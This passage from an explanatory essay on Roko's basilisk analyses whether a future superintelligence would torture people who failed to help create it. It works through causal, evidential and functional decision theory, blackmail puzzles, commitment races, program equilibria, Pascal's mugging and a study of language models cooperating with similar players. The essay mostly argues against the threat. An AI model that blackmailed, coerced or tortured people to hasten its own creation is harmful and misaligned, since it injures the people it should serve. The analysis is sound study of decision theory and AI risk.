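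Bob's case also fails some of the conditions Kavka set for his paradox. Kavka required that the intention would very likely prevent the offence, whereas Roko expected many donors to fall short. Kavka's later book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* also requires that the probabilities and harms make the intention clearly worth having on utilitarian grounds. Roko's figure of 10⁵⁰ lives can satisfy this condition only if forming the intention helps to save those lives.

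Kavka's defence of the nation depends on the "autonomous effects" of an intention, his term for effects it can have even if nobody acts on it. The nation's intention may deter an attack because the nation has it before the enemy decides. Alice has already decided by the time Bob can form an intention, so his intention cannot prevent anything.

### Why Bob cannot bind himself in time

According to *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong's baron needs to make a credible commitment and also to decide after the countess does, so that he can react to her choice but she cannot react to his. Bob meets the timing requirement because he comes into existence after Alice has chosen. But for the same reason, he cannot bind himself before she chooses, as the baron can. Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted", but it did not exist when a precommitment could have influenced donors.

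Bob might try to bind himself as soon as someone switches him on. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers an AI that follows CDT and can rewrite its own decision procedure. Such an AI would rewrite itself to do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the rewrite, because the change can influence later predictions about it. It would not do so for problems that had already begun.

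In one example, a researcher has an AI's original code and threatens to release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the AI paid him $100 million. He will release it only if he becomes confident that the AI will pay. The AI could rewrite itself so that it would never pay, but under causal decision theory (CDT) it sees no point, because the researcher bases his prediction on the original code. It assumes that he may release the virus anyway, in which case paying would save it $50 million. If it were certain that he would predict payment, it would give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

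That AI is the victim of blackmail, whereas Bob is the blackmailer, but the timing is the same. Alice makes her prediction before Bob can change anything about himself. If he started out following CDT, he would therefore never have a reason to make himself an agent that punishes her. He would punish her only if he followed a logical decision theory from the start or his designers built the punishment into him.

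A defender of Roko's argument could reply that an agent with the right decision theory does not need to bind itself at any particular moment. Bob's program determines what he will do, and Alice can reason about the program before anyone runs it, just as she can work out what a calculator will show before she turns it on. The reply is coherent, but it assumes Alice knows which program people will run. Those people will choose it after she decides, and they may take the danger of blackmail into account. Roko wanted them to choose one that could not make such threats.

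Alice, by contrast, is alive when a commitment could still make a difference. Schelling pointed out that a threat cannot deter someone who has already committed to the act it is meant to prevent. If Alice can firmly commit to refusing before anyone builds Bob, she has the advantage that a blackmailer normally tries to gain by committing first.

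## Why the future AI would have little reason to punish anyone

Even if Alice never commits herself to anything, Bob may have no reason to punish her. Roko's version of Bob is also supposed to share humanity's values, which makes torture an odd choice for him.

### Punishment cannot change the past

Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change whether they helped to build it. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle when he discussed the argument on Reddit in 2014. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT), which judges actions by what they cause, would therefore spare everyone, even if punishing them took few resources.

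He conceded that this objection depends on CDT, which advises defecting even against an exact copy of oneself. He and many others reject that advice, and he wrote that most challenges to it are "implicitly challenges to the first obvious reason why Roko's Basilisk would never work". If an AI can have a reason to cooperate with a copy it cannot influence, it may also have a reason to carry out a threat against someone who predicted it.

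The concession is too generous, because a theory can recommend cooperating with a copy and still give Bob no reason to punish. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is an example. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A player who can already see the million learns nothing about it from her own choice, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Bob is in a similar position if he can look up what Alice gave. Punishing her would neither cause her to have given more nor be evidence that she had.

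Bob therefore needs an updateless theory, such as functional decision theory. Casper illustrates how demanding this is with a puzzle called the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor has tossed a coin. On heads, it would have given you $10 if it predicted that you would pay $1 on tails. The coin came up tails, and it now asks you for the dollar. Refusing saves you $1, but before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4.50 on average, so an updateless agent pays. Bob would have to reason the same way after Alice refuses, and punish her at a loss because the same policy would have brought in money if she had been easier to frighten.

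A superintelligence might well have reasons to abandon CDT. In another of Casper's games, a predictor puts −$1 in the box it expects you to choose and $3 in the other. An agent following CDT treats the contents as independent of its choice, so it expects to win at least $1 a round on average and keeps playing, but it loses $1 every time. An AI that foresaw such losses would want to rewrite itself, but Soares and Fallenstein showed that CDT would give it no reason to do so for the sake of a prediction already made, such as Alice's. Casper also suggests that a system could be superhuman in nearly everything and still keep a flaw like this indefinitely. If so, we can infer little from Bob's intelligence about which decision theory he would follow.

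### How current language models treat similar players

There is some evidence on whether real AI systems take such correlations into account. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times.

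When the researchers did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. Six of those eight always defected at 0 percent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of samples at 80 percent similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. The ninth model, GPT-4o, mixed the two choices throughout.

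The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was self-interested. The reasoning was that a similar player would probably make the same choice, so cooperating would lead to a better outcome. When similarity was high, reasoning in the style of Hofstadter's superrationality appeared in up to 96 percent of the samples. The assumption that all AI systems will follow CDT is therefore a weak reason to dismiss Roko's argument.

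But these models only had to cooperate for a larger payoff, and none had to accept a loss to punish someone for a past choice. Their behaviour was also too erratic to be good evidence of a settled decision theory. In a further test, the researchers told five of the models that the similarity score came from random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified such a score as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent.

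Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to favour EDT more. Even if that trend continued, it would not help Roko's argument, because an AI that followed EDT and knew what Alice had given would still not punish her.

### Bluffing is cheaper

Even if Bob is updateless, he would still like people to expect punishment without his having to inflict it. Yudkowsky compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in which you convince the other player that you will cooperate and then defect, which for Bob means punishing no one.

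An updateless agent gives up a bluff only if other people would have predicted it, so Bob's choice depends on whether people can tell a Bob who would really punish them from one who would not. Suppose again that Bob gains 100 from each person who complies and loses 5 for each person he punishes. If 30 percent of people would comply with a bluffing Bob, he gains an average of 30 per person. A sincere Bob who persuaded the same 30 percent would lose 3.50 per person by punishing the rest, leaving him with 26.50. He does better than the bluffer only if his sincerity raises the share who comply above one third.

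That is a rise of only about 3.3 percentage points, so the bluffing objection is weaker than it looks. Alice doesn't need to be certain. If punishment takes few resources, Bob would have a reason to follow through even if what people expect is only loosely connected to what he would do.

But there seems to be no connection between Alice's fear and whether the eventual Bob would carry out the threat. Her fear comes from Roko's post or a retelling of it, and those texts would read the same whether he was sincere or bluffing. She can try to imagine his reasoning, but RationalWiki compares a human modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human. People are fairly good at predicting each other because they can use their own minds as a guide. Someone who does this with a superintelligence is making up a story based on her own fears.

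### What Alice would have to know

Research on programs that read each other's source code gives an idea of the knowledge required. Suppose two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other before it chooses. One person submits this program: "Cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine. Otherwise, defect." If the other person submits the same text, each gets $10. Any different program would get $1 at most, because the first program would defect against it. Neither person can gain by switching, which makes the pair a "program equilibrium". But a single extra space in one of the programs would make both defect.

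The mathematician Andrew Critch and others have studied a more flexible method, in which programs look for proofs about each other. Let *x* be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Each program cooperates if it can prove that □*x* implies *x*. This looks circular, since each seems to be waiting for the other, but a result called Payor's lemma shows that both will cooperate:

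1. If *x* is true, then "□*x* implies *x*" is true as well. This is ordinary logic.
2. So if *x* is provable, "□*x* implies *x*" is provable too.
3. If "□*x* implies *x*" is provable, both programs cooperate, because that is how their authors wrote them. So *x* is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that □*x* implies *x*.
5. Step 4 is itself a proof, so "□*x* implies *x*" is provable.
6. By step 3, both programs cooperate.

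The two programs can differ in length, language and everything else, as long as step 3 holds for both. It has to hold in every case, so if one program contained a hidden instruction to defect on Tuesdays, the proof would fail. The programs need each other's code, but they don't need infinite computing power, because Critch has proved that a related method works for programs that can search only through proofs of limited length.

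Alice's equivalent of step 3 would be "Bob punishes people who refuse". To prove it, she would have to show that his program contains no instruction to cancel the punishment once it no longer serves a purpose. She cannot check the program, because nobody has written it yet. General facts about Bob, such as that he is intelligent and wants to have existed sooner, don't prove it either, because they would also be true if he were bluffing.

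She also has no reason to try. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides want to verify that the other will cooperate, because both gain from cooperating. Alice would be doing difficult research whose only result was to expose her to blackmail. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed in this way even on purpose. In another comment that year, which RationalWiki quotes, he compared the basilisk to the *Necronomicon*, the book of forbidden knowledge in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He thought that even if everything else in the argument were right, you would need fairly detailed knowledge of the AI before it tried to harm you.

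Bob may not need proof, since a weak connection could be enough for him. Alice might gain a few percentage points of accuracy from general reasoning about what powerful agents tend to do, and nobody has shown that she couldn't. But she can also reason that bluffing takes fewer resources than carrying out a threat, so if general reasoning is any guide to Bob's behaviour, it suggests he would spare her.

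### Whether a humane AI would torture anyone

Yudkowsky gave a probability of "~0" that a "Friendly" AI would torture people for not helping to create it. "Friendly" was his word for an AI that preserves human values, and he considered torture and blackmail contrary to those values. Roko answered that the punishment would be unjust but utilitarian. He had some reason to expect LessWrong's readers to take this seriously, because Yudkowsky had argued there in 2007 that it would be better to torture one person for 50 years than to let a vast enough number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye.

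A rough calculation shows why Roko's answer has some force. If the AI tortured 5,000 donors for 50 years each, it would inflict 250,000 years of torture. If it could also have given 40 more years of life to each of the 150,000 people who die every day, each day of delay would mean 6 million years of life lost. Even if a year of torture is a hundred times as bad as a year of life is good, the torture would be worth it if the threat brought the AI into existence about four days sooner. Roko's figure of 10⁵⁰ future lives would make the case for torture stronger.

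So a strict utilitarian could accept this much harm, but the calculation fails because it assumes that the torture makes the AI arrive sooner. If Bob repeats the calculation after he exists, and his real policy never affected what anyone expected, he finds 250,000 years of torture and no benefit. A utilitarian AI has a stronger reason than a selfish one to call off a useless punishment, because the victims' suffering matters to him.

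A utilitarian would also look for a less harmful incentive. Roko imagined a future of "fun and plenty", in which an AI could promise donors a generous reward that would use few resources and hurt no one. Yet his post offered them nothing better than escaping punishment. A defender could reply that an extra reward would mean little to people who already have plenty, whereas hell would frighten anyone. Even if that's true, it doesn't explain why the AI would choose a "living hell" over a milder penalty, such as a smaller share of the plenty.

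If the AI could simulate dead people accurately enough to punish them, as the popular version assumes, it could presumably also reconstruct the people who died while waiting for it. RationalWiki points out that this would make their deaths meaningless, so the AI would have much less reason to arrive early. It would still have a reason to prevent human extinction, since otherwise nobody would build it.

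The science fiction writer Charles Stross objected that if the AI develops by repeatedly improving a simpler "seed" program, people alive today have only a very indirect role in creating it. He compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee her descendant. Roko's argument doesn't depend on blame, since it treats punishment as an incentive and admits that it is unjust. But Stross's point still weakens the AI's reason to punish, because the less a donation helps create the AI, the less the AI gains by using threats to get it.

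RationalWiki adds that Bob could not be sure his own world was real. A more powerful AI might be simulating him to see whether he would torture people, and might punish him if he did. But Bob could just as easily imagine an AI that punishes mercy. The possibility of being tested gives him a reason for restraint only if he thinks an AI that punishes torture is more likely than one that punishes mercy.

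### Whether anyone would build it

Yudkowsky said that if he had expected a particular design to torture people, he would have built a different AI. Roko also wanted a different design, which is why he proposed replacing CEV. The designers would have a personal motive too, since anyone who worked on reducing existential risk was a potential victim. The more convincing they found Roko's argument, the more carefully they would avoid building the AI it describes.

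Well-meaning designers protect people only if they foresee the problem and know how to prevent it. They might fail at either, and someone else might build a superintelligence first. An AI with inhuman goals could also benefit from being built sooner, and it would have no moral objection to torture. Humane values and well-meaning designers are good reasons to doubt Roko's own scenario, but they do not rule out every variant of it.

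### Which objections are decisive

Punishment cannot change the past, which rules it out for an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT), and for one that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and already knows what people gave. Nobody knows which decision theory a superintelligence would follow, so this objection only lowers the probability of punishment. The argument that the AI would have humane values also only lowers the probability, because its designers might fail to give it those values.

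The strongest objection is that people know too little about Bob, because it applies whatever his values are. If what people expect does not depend on what he would really do, even an updateless Bob gains nothing from a policy of punishment. This objection is decisive on its own as long as people know nothing about him. The LessWrong post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* disagrees with the site's apparent consensus and calls the reasons for thinking humans are immune inconclusive. Yudkowsky also said he knew of other obstacles but would not describe them, in case someone found a way around them, so nobody else can judge how strong they are.

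People might one day know much more about Bob. Engineers about to switch him on could study his actual code, and their expectations might then depend on what he would really do. But they could also rewrite him.

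## Whether a rational person would give in to such a threat

Alice cannot rewrite Bob, but she can decide in advance how she will respond to threats. A blackmailer who knows that his target will refuse has no reason to threaten her. In the earlier model, Bob gains 100 from each person who complies and loses 5 for each person he punishes. If none of 1,000 people comply, he loses 5,000 by punishing them all, so he does better to leave them alone. Not everyone has to refuse, because Bob comes out behind whenever fewer than about 4.8 percent comply.

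But Alice is only one of the thousand. If 100 of the others comply, the policy earns Bob 5,500, and he punishes Alice along with everyone else who refuses. Refusing protects her only if Bob considers each person separately and punishes only those on whom the threat could have worked. If he could predict everyone perfectly, he would threaten only the 100 people who give in, and he would never have to punish anybody. Roko expected many donors to suffer, which could happen only if the AI misjudged them or punished people whether or not the threat could have worked on them.

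### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares test the three main decision theories on a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that, once run, will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect. The victim has just received a letter saying that the program is running.

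Under causal decision theory (CDT), the victim pays because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she also pays, because refusing would be a sure sign that she was about to lose the larger sum. Under either theory, she would gladly have committed to refusing before the letter arrived, but once it arrives she sees no reason to refuse.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), the victim considers what would follow from each answer her decision procedure could give to such a letter. The blackmailer foresees the answer and runs the program only if it is to pay. The victim therefore loses $1,000 if her procedure's answer is to pay and nothing if it is to refuse, so she refuses even after receiving the letter.

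A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends the letter to someone who would refuse. A more realistic blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that 0.09 percent of the time, she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusers then lose $900 on average, while people who pay always lose $1,000. Functional decision theory (FDT) still recommends refusing, even when the victim can tell that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

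Paying and refusing cost the same on average when the blackmailer's error rate is 0.1 percent. (Yudkowsky and Soares write that the victim should pay if the rate is 0.011 percent, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they probably meant 0.11 percent.) In general, under FDT, the victim should refuse only if the error rate is lower than the demand divided by the damage.

FDT can therefore recommend giving in to a threat. In the earlier example, Alice loses 10 if she complies and 1,000 if she is punished. She should refuse if there is less than a 1 percent chance that Bob will exist and punish someone with her disposition. If the punishment would make her lose 1,000,000, that chance must be below one in 100,000. A disposition to refuse helps her only to the extent that Bob's policy depends on it, and the worse the punishment, the stronger that dependence must be.

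Soares and Fallenstein illustrate another weakness of EDT with a trick that involves no threat. An AI that invests in the stock market thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The AI knows that he will ask it for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't.

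Under EDT, the AI pays when the request arrives, because paying would prove that there is no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent one. An AI that pays loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an AI that refuses. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

### Telling a threat from a trade

FDT has no special rule about threats. Under FDT, the traveller in the desert should pay the driver who rescued her, although by then she is safe and gains nothing by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares set the payment at $1,000 and the loss at $1,000,000 in both this case and the blackmail case. The results below assume that the driver and the blackmailer both predict perfectly.

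| Who wants $1,000 | Result for someone who would pay | Result for someone who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| The blackmailer | −$1,000 | $0 |

People who would pay the driver are better off for it, but people who would pay the blackmailer would be better off if she knew they would refuse. In July 2010 Yudkowsky similarly advised LessWrong's readers to accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore all acausal blackmail. He thought this was obviously right but acknowledged that nobody had formally proved it.

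However, the table depends on how the blackmailer treats people she expects to refuse. If she ran the program against them too, her row would be identical to the driver's, and FDT would recommend paying her. Most people would still say she was making a threat.

A more natural test is to ask what would have happened if the other party had done nothing. By this test, the driver is making an offer, since the traveller would otherwise have died, and the blackmailer is making a threat, since the victim would otherwise have been fine.

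This test needs a baseline, and for a future AI it is unclear what the baseline should be. Suppose Bob ends all disease, then gives each donor a mansion and everyone else a small flat. This is a generous offer compared with a world without Bob, but it penalises people who didn't donate compared with a world in which he shares his wealth equally. Decision theorists have no accepted formal account that picks the right baseline and so separates threats from offers in every case. Roko's scenario is easy to classify as a threat because a "living hell" is worse than either baseline. The problem is harder for milder versions, and for AIs that would have to apply a definition of a threat without human judgement.

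### Why an AI might not fix its own weakness

Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays the mechanical blackmailer but wishes she had committed earlier to refusing. An AI that follows CDT might not make that commitment even if it could rewrite its own code. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro-blackmail case, a researcher already holds the AI's original code before he threatens to release a virus, so rewriting the code later would not change the copy he has.

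The researcher predicts what a copy of the old code would do, and the AI thinks its own choice cannot affect that. If the copy would refuse, the AI is already safe, and if the copy would give in, the AI would rather give in too.

The paper identifies two faults in this reasoning. The first is that CDT chooses an act only after the threat has arrived. An AI can correct this by choosing a policy for every situation in advance and sticking to it. That is enough if the researcher gets the code later, but it doesn't help with retro-blackmail because of the second fault, which is that the AI still treats the copy's policy as independent of its own. To correct this, the AI also has to recognise that it and the copy are working through the same problem in the same way. If it decides to rewrite itself, so will the copy, and the researcher will see that he has nothing to gain.

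Alice is in a better position than this AI. Bob will come into existence after she makes her commitment, and he can read about it. So even under CDT she has a reason to commit publicly to refusing, because her commitment would affect what Bob later knows about her. Retro-blackmail would threaten her only if Bob based his policy on something older than the commitment, such as a record of how easily she gave in to bullies at school.

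### The case for paying

Many philosophers think FDT is terrible advice for anyone who has already received a blackmail letter. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* includes parts of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which a philosophy journal rejected. He imagines that a blackmailer could ruin you by revealing something you have done, but will keep quiet for $1. He thinks you would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, you should consider that people who refuse rarely get blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

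Schwarz adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone in the future. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT also recommends paying the dollar unless the blackmailer makes fewer than one mistake in a million. No human blackmailer is that accurate, so the two theories disagree only about blackmailers who predict with superhuman accuracy.

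William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates the objection more vividly with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. The right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

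FDT recommends taking the left box. People with that policy almost never find a bomb in it, so they save $100. Under FDT, the policy is worthwhile unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill considers this absurd. He argues that if you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the better one, and that any acceptable decision theory must recommend this.

Abram Demski, who worked on decision theory at MIRI, replied that you should not judge a choice without saying how people come to face it. If a process puts the bomb in front of people based on a prediction, the right policy is the one that does best on average across everything the process might do. Taking the left box is easily the best policy by that measure. The LessWrong post *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* also rejects Schwarz's criticisms, and one commenter argues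 that a trivial expected value calculation shows that agents who win don't give in to blackmail. But that calculation includes the people the blackmailer leaves alone, and Schwarz's complaint is that they are irrelevant to someone who has already received the letter.

In response to this complaint, another LessWrong user, dxu, argued that the "you" who seems to be reading the letter may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction of how you would react to it. If so, refusing would stop her from ever sending the real letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself. That is reasonable if the blackmailer is human, because a human's prediction would be far too crude to contain a version of him that has experiences. He would have less reason to be sure if the blackmailer could simulate him in full detail.

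Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also grants that refusers may do better over a lifetime, but points out that this doesn't require FDT. Someone who follows CDT and has a strong sense of pride would rather see himself and the blackmailer both ruined than submit, so blackmailers will avoid him too. In the earlier example, complying meant a loss of 10 for Alice, and refusing exposed her to an expected harm of 50. If giving in to a threat were itself worse for her by more than 40, she would refuse under CDT.

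MacAskill similarly distinguishes between the right act and the right sort of person to be. He thinks causal decision theory can recommend becoming someone who refuses blackmail, because of how others will then treat you, while still counting each refusal as a mistake.

So the critics and the defenders agree that it is good to be known as someone who refuses, and that Bob has no reason to adopt the policy if enough people are known to refuse. They disagree about what Alice should do if she becomes convinced that he will punish her anyway.

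### The argument in 2026

The dispute continued in 2026, and neither side conceded much. In June, the blog Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. One of its examples is a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, which would clearly make believing in it harmful. A reader of the essay's LessWrong version answered that, for any decision theory, one can invent a world where believing in it is harmful, and that FDT wins in fair problems.

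Yudkowsky and Soares defended Newcomb's problem in the same way, by arguing that it is fair, meaning that the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves and not on which theory it follows. Fairness is a sensible standard for comparing theories, but it wouldn't help Alice if Bob were unfair. An AI might punish people more severely for having sworn to resist it, as some governments do with dissidents.

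*Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment*, a July 2026 essay, says the debate is at an impasse because each side refuses to give up its intuitions. It suggests that LessWrong's theories have a different purpose from academic ones and are best understood as theories of commitment. That reading fits blackmail well, since everyone agrees that committing in advance would help, although blackmailers can make commitments too.

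### Commitment races

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo described the commitment races problem. If each side can gain by committing first, both have a reason to hurry, and they may end up with commitments that are disastrous in combination. Armstrong's example of the baron and the countess shows how this happens. Each would lose 100 if their affair were revealed, and the baron wants 10 to keep quiet.

| | The countess will pay if threatened | The countess will never pay |
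|---|---|---|
| **The baron makes no threat** | 0 for both | 0 for both |
| **The baron is bound to carry out his threat** | 10 for him, −10 for her | −100 for both |

If the countess commits first and the baron knows it, he makes no threat. If the baron commits first and she knows it, she pays. If both commit before learning what the other has done, each loses 100. When the baron is unsure whether she will pay, the threat is worth making only if he thinks the chance that she will never pay is less than one in eleven.

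Each might try to defeat the other's commitment with a broader one. The baron could vow to carry out his threat even against someone who has vowed never to pay, and she could vow to ignore vows of that kind. Agents that predict each other can do this without communicating, and living first doesn't decide the outcome. Alice lives before Bob, but his program could still include a rule to punish everyone who refused, whatever they had committed to. He would lose 5 for each refuser and gain nothing unless the rule frightened other people into complying.

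If Bob followed this rule and Alice knew it, complying could be rational for her even under FDT. Refusing would no longer make punishment less likely, so she would again have to weigh the burden of complying against the expected harm of punishment. Someone who plans to refuse is assuming that few AIs would be built to make threats whether or not the threats work.

### Yudkowsky's five-sixths rule

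Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that sensible agents don't have to win such races. His example is a game in which two people can share $10. One demands a share, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose you think $5 each is fair, and the other player insists on $6. Always accepting gets you $4 and teaches people to make greedy demands, but if you always refuse, you get nothing.

Yudkowsky's answer is to accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Demanding $6 then earns the other player a little under $5 on average, while a fair demand would have earned the full $5. The other player therefore gains nothing by demanding more, however early or firmly they commit to it. The same method works for any larger demand, so you would accept a demand for $8 slightly less than 5/8 of the time.

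Against a demand for $6, the rule gets you about $3.33 on average, instead of the $4 you would get by giving in. But it avoids the worst result of a commitment race, because two people who honestly disagree about what is fair will still reach a deal most of the time. If one thinks $6 is fair and the other thinks $5 is, they lose the money only about one time in six.

Blackmail differs from this game in two ways. First, the target usually thinks she owes the blackmailer nothing, and if the fair payment is zero, following the rule means always refusing. Second, the rule limits what the other side can gain, but not what the target can lose. You lose $4 by rejecting a demand for $6, but Alice might lose everything by refusing Bob. If she follows the rule, an AI that cares about gains has no reason to threaten her, but an AI that would punish her regardless might still do so.

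### What nobody has proved

No theorem shows that an agent following a logical decision theory is safe from blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does systematically worse than a rival. But they have no formal definition of a fair problem, and say they don't yet know what it would mean for a decision theory to be optimal.

One of their games shows why fairness is hard to define. Suppose someone punishes any agent that acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That FDT agent always loses, while agents that follow other theories may win. The game looks unfair, yet it punishes agents only for what they do. Having each agent play against a copy of itself could make the game fairer, but nobody has found a general way to make such corrections.

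Demski's defence has a similar limit. He argues that updateless decision theory is optimal in a clear sense, because it picks the policy with the highest expected value given what the agent believed at the start. But he limits this claim to single-player games, and blackmail needs at least two players. When both players are choosing policies, the best policy for each depends on the other's, which is how commitment races begin.

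It is also unclear which predictions an FDT agent should treat as depending on its decision. MacAskill points out that a predictor in Newcomb's problem could do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading of FDT, her guess is then merely correlated with the agent's choice, so the agent should ignore it and take both boxes.

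The same reasoning applies to blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer writes to every Scot because he has heard that Scots usually pay. One Scot's decision to refuse would not affect whether he wrote to her, so under FDT she should pay, as she should under CDT. If Bob judged Alice only by how people generally respond to threats when frightened, her resolve to refuse would not protect her either.

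## How much weight a remote and uncertain threat deserves

If a policy of refusing might not protect Alice, she has to treat Bob's threat like any other risk. Complying makes sense if her loss from it is smaller than the chance of punishment multiplied by the harm the punishment would do. By this rule, a large enough harm can make complying worthwhile even when the chance is tiny. If the chance is one in a billion, a loss of 10 units is worthwhile whenever the harm is above 10 billion units, and whoever tells the story can make the harm as large as they like.

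### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God even if you doubt that he exists. A religious life requires finite sacrifices, whereas heaven is infinitely good. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so it doesn't matter how unlikely God is.

Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* lists four main objections to Pascal's wager, which apply to the basilisk to different degrees. One is that people cannot force themselves to believe something, but Roko's AI wants money, which a donor can give without believing anything. Another is that infinite values may make no sense, but Roko's punishment is finite. A third is that it may be wrong to believe in God for a payoff. Brecka, in *Pascal's Wager Makes Being an Atheist Supererogatory*, raises the related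 moral objection that it is unacceptable to deny infinite happiness to people who don't wager. Roko conceded that his AI's punishment would be unjust, which is a reason to doubt that a benevolent AI would inflict it. The fourth objection, that there are many possible gods, applies fully to the basilisk.

As RationalWiki points out, Roko also demanded far more than Pascal did, and he offered only an escape from punishment, while Pascal offered heaven. Refusing to donate makes Roko's threat less likely to come true, because donations affect whether the AI exists, whereas nobody's bet affects whether God exists.

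Pascal's mugging is a closer match because it involves no infinities. Yudkowsky coined the term on LessWrong in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a dialogue about it. In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money the next day. When Pascal doesn't believe him, the mugger answers that if there is even one chance in 1,000 that he is honest, Pascal should accept a promise of 2,000 times the money. He keeps raising the offer faster than Pascal's doubts grow, and Pascal finally hands over the wallet in return for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. In one of Yudkowsky's own versions, the mugger instead threatens to run a program that simulates and kills a vast number of people unless he is given five dollars.

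The mugger at least exists and has stated his demand, whereas Alice has to work out Bob's demand herself. Someone in the LessWrong discussion *Are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal* asks for a reason to ignore acausal extortion that is more persuasive than the reasons for not paying Pascal's mugger. One person replies that people choose whether such extortion works, because acting on thoughts about it creates the incentive to extort them. That is a good reason to refuse an AI that responds to people's policies, but it doesn't help against one that would punish them regardless.

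RationalWiki cites Pascal's mugging as a reason to ignore tiny probabilities of huge consequences. But the thought experiment only shows that multiplying a consequence's probability by its size can lead to a conclusion almost everyone rejects. Philosophers still disagree about which step in the reasoning to give up.

Roko himself multiplied 10⁵⁰ lives by a chance of one in a billion. The product, 10⁴¹ lives, would give an altruist a reason to donate even if no AI ever punished anyone. But he later put the probability of harm at about one in 500, which is not a tiny chance. People sensibly insure against smaller risks, so anyone who disagrees with him on this point has to dispute the estimate.

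### Rival AIs

The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager also applies to Roko's Basilisk. Pascal considered a God who rewards belief, but *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical God of Atheism who hides from the world to test people's scepticism and tortures anyone who believes in him anyway. For every AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it, one can imagine another that punishes those who did. Yudkowsky made this point in the original discussion in 2010, ten years before Roko accepted it.

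Several such AIs appear in fiction. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer called AM blames humanity for its tortured existence, kills almost everyone and torments the five survivors. In Ben Roth's short story *Roko's Wager* (2022), the basilisk takes revenge on the people who helped it, because they brought it into a "world of boredom and pain".

Another possible rival would punish people for yielding to threats, or at least make yielding useless. In his angry reply to Roko, quoted in LessWrong's entry on the basilisk, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI would probably cancel out the impact of anyone who gave in to real blackmail, so that no superintelligence would have a reason to try it.

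To see how far the objection goes, suppose there are two possible AIs. A punishes people who didn't help, and B punishes people who did. Either punishment would do harm of 10¹⁵, and Alice still loses 10 by complying with A. Each chance below is the chance that the AI exists and carries out its punishment.

| Chance of A, in billionths | Chance of B, in billionths | Expected loss if Alice refuses | Expected loss if she complies | Better choice |
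|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | Refuse |
| 1.001 | 1 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,010 | Comply |
| 1 | 1.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,010 | Refuse |

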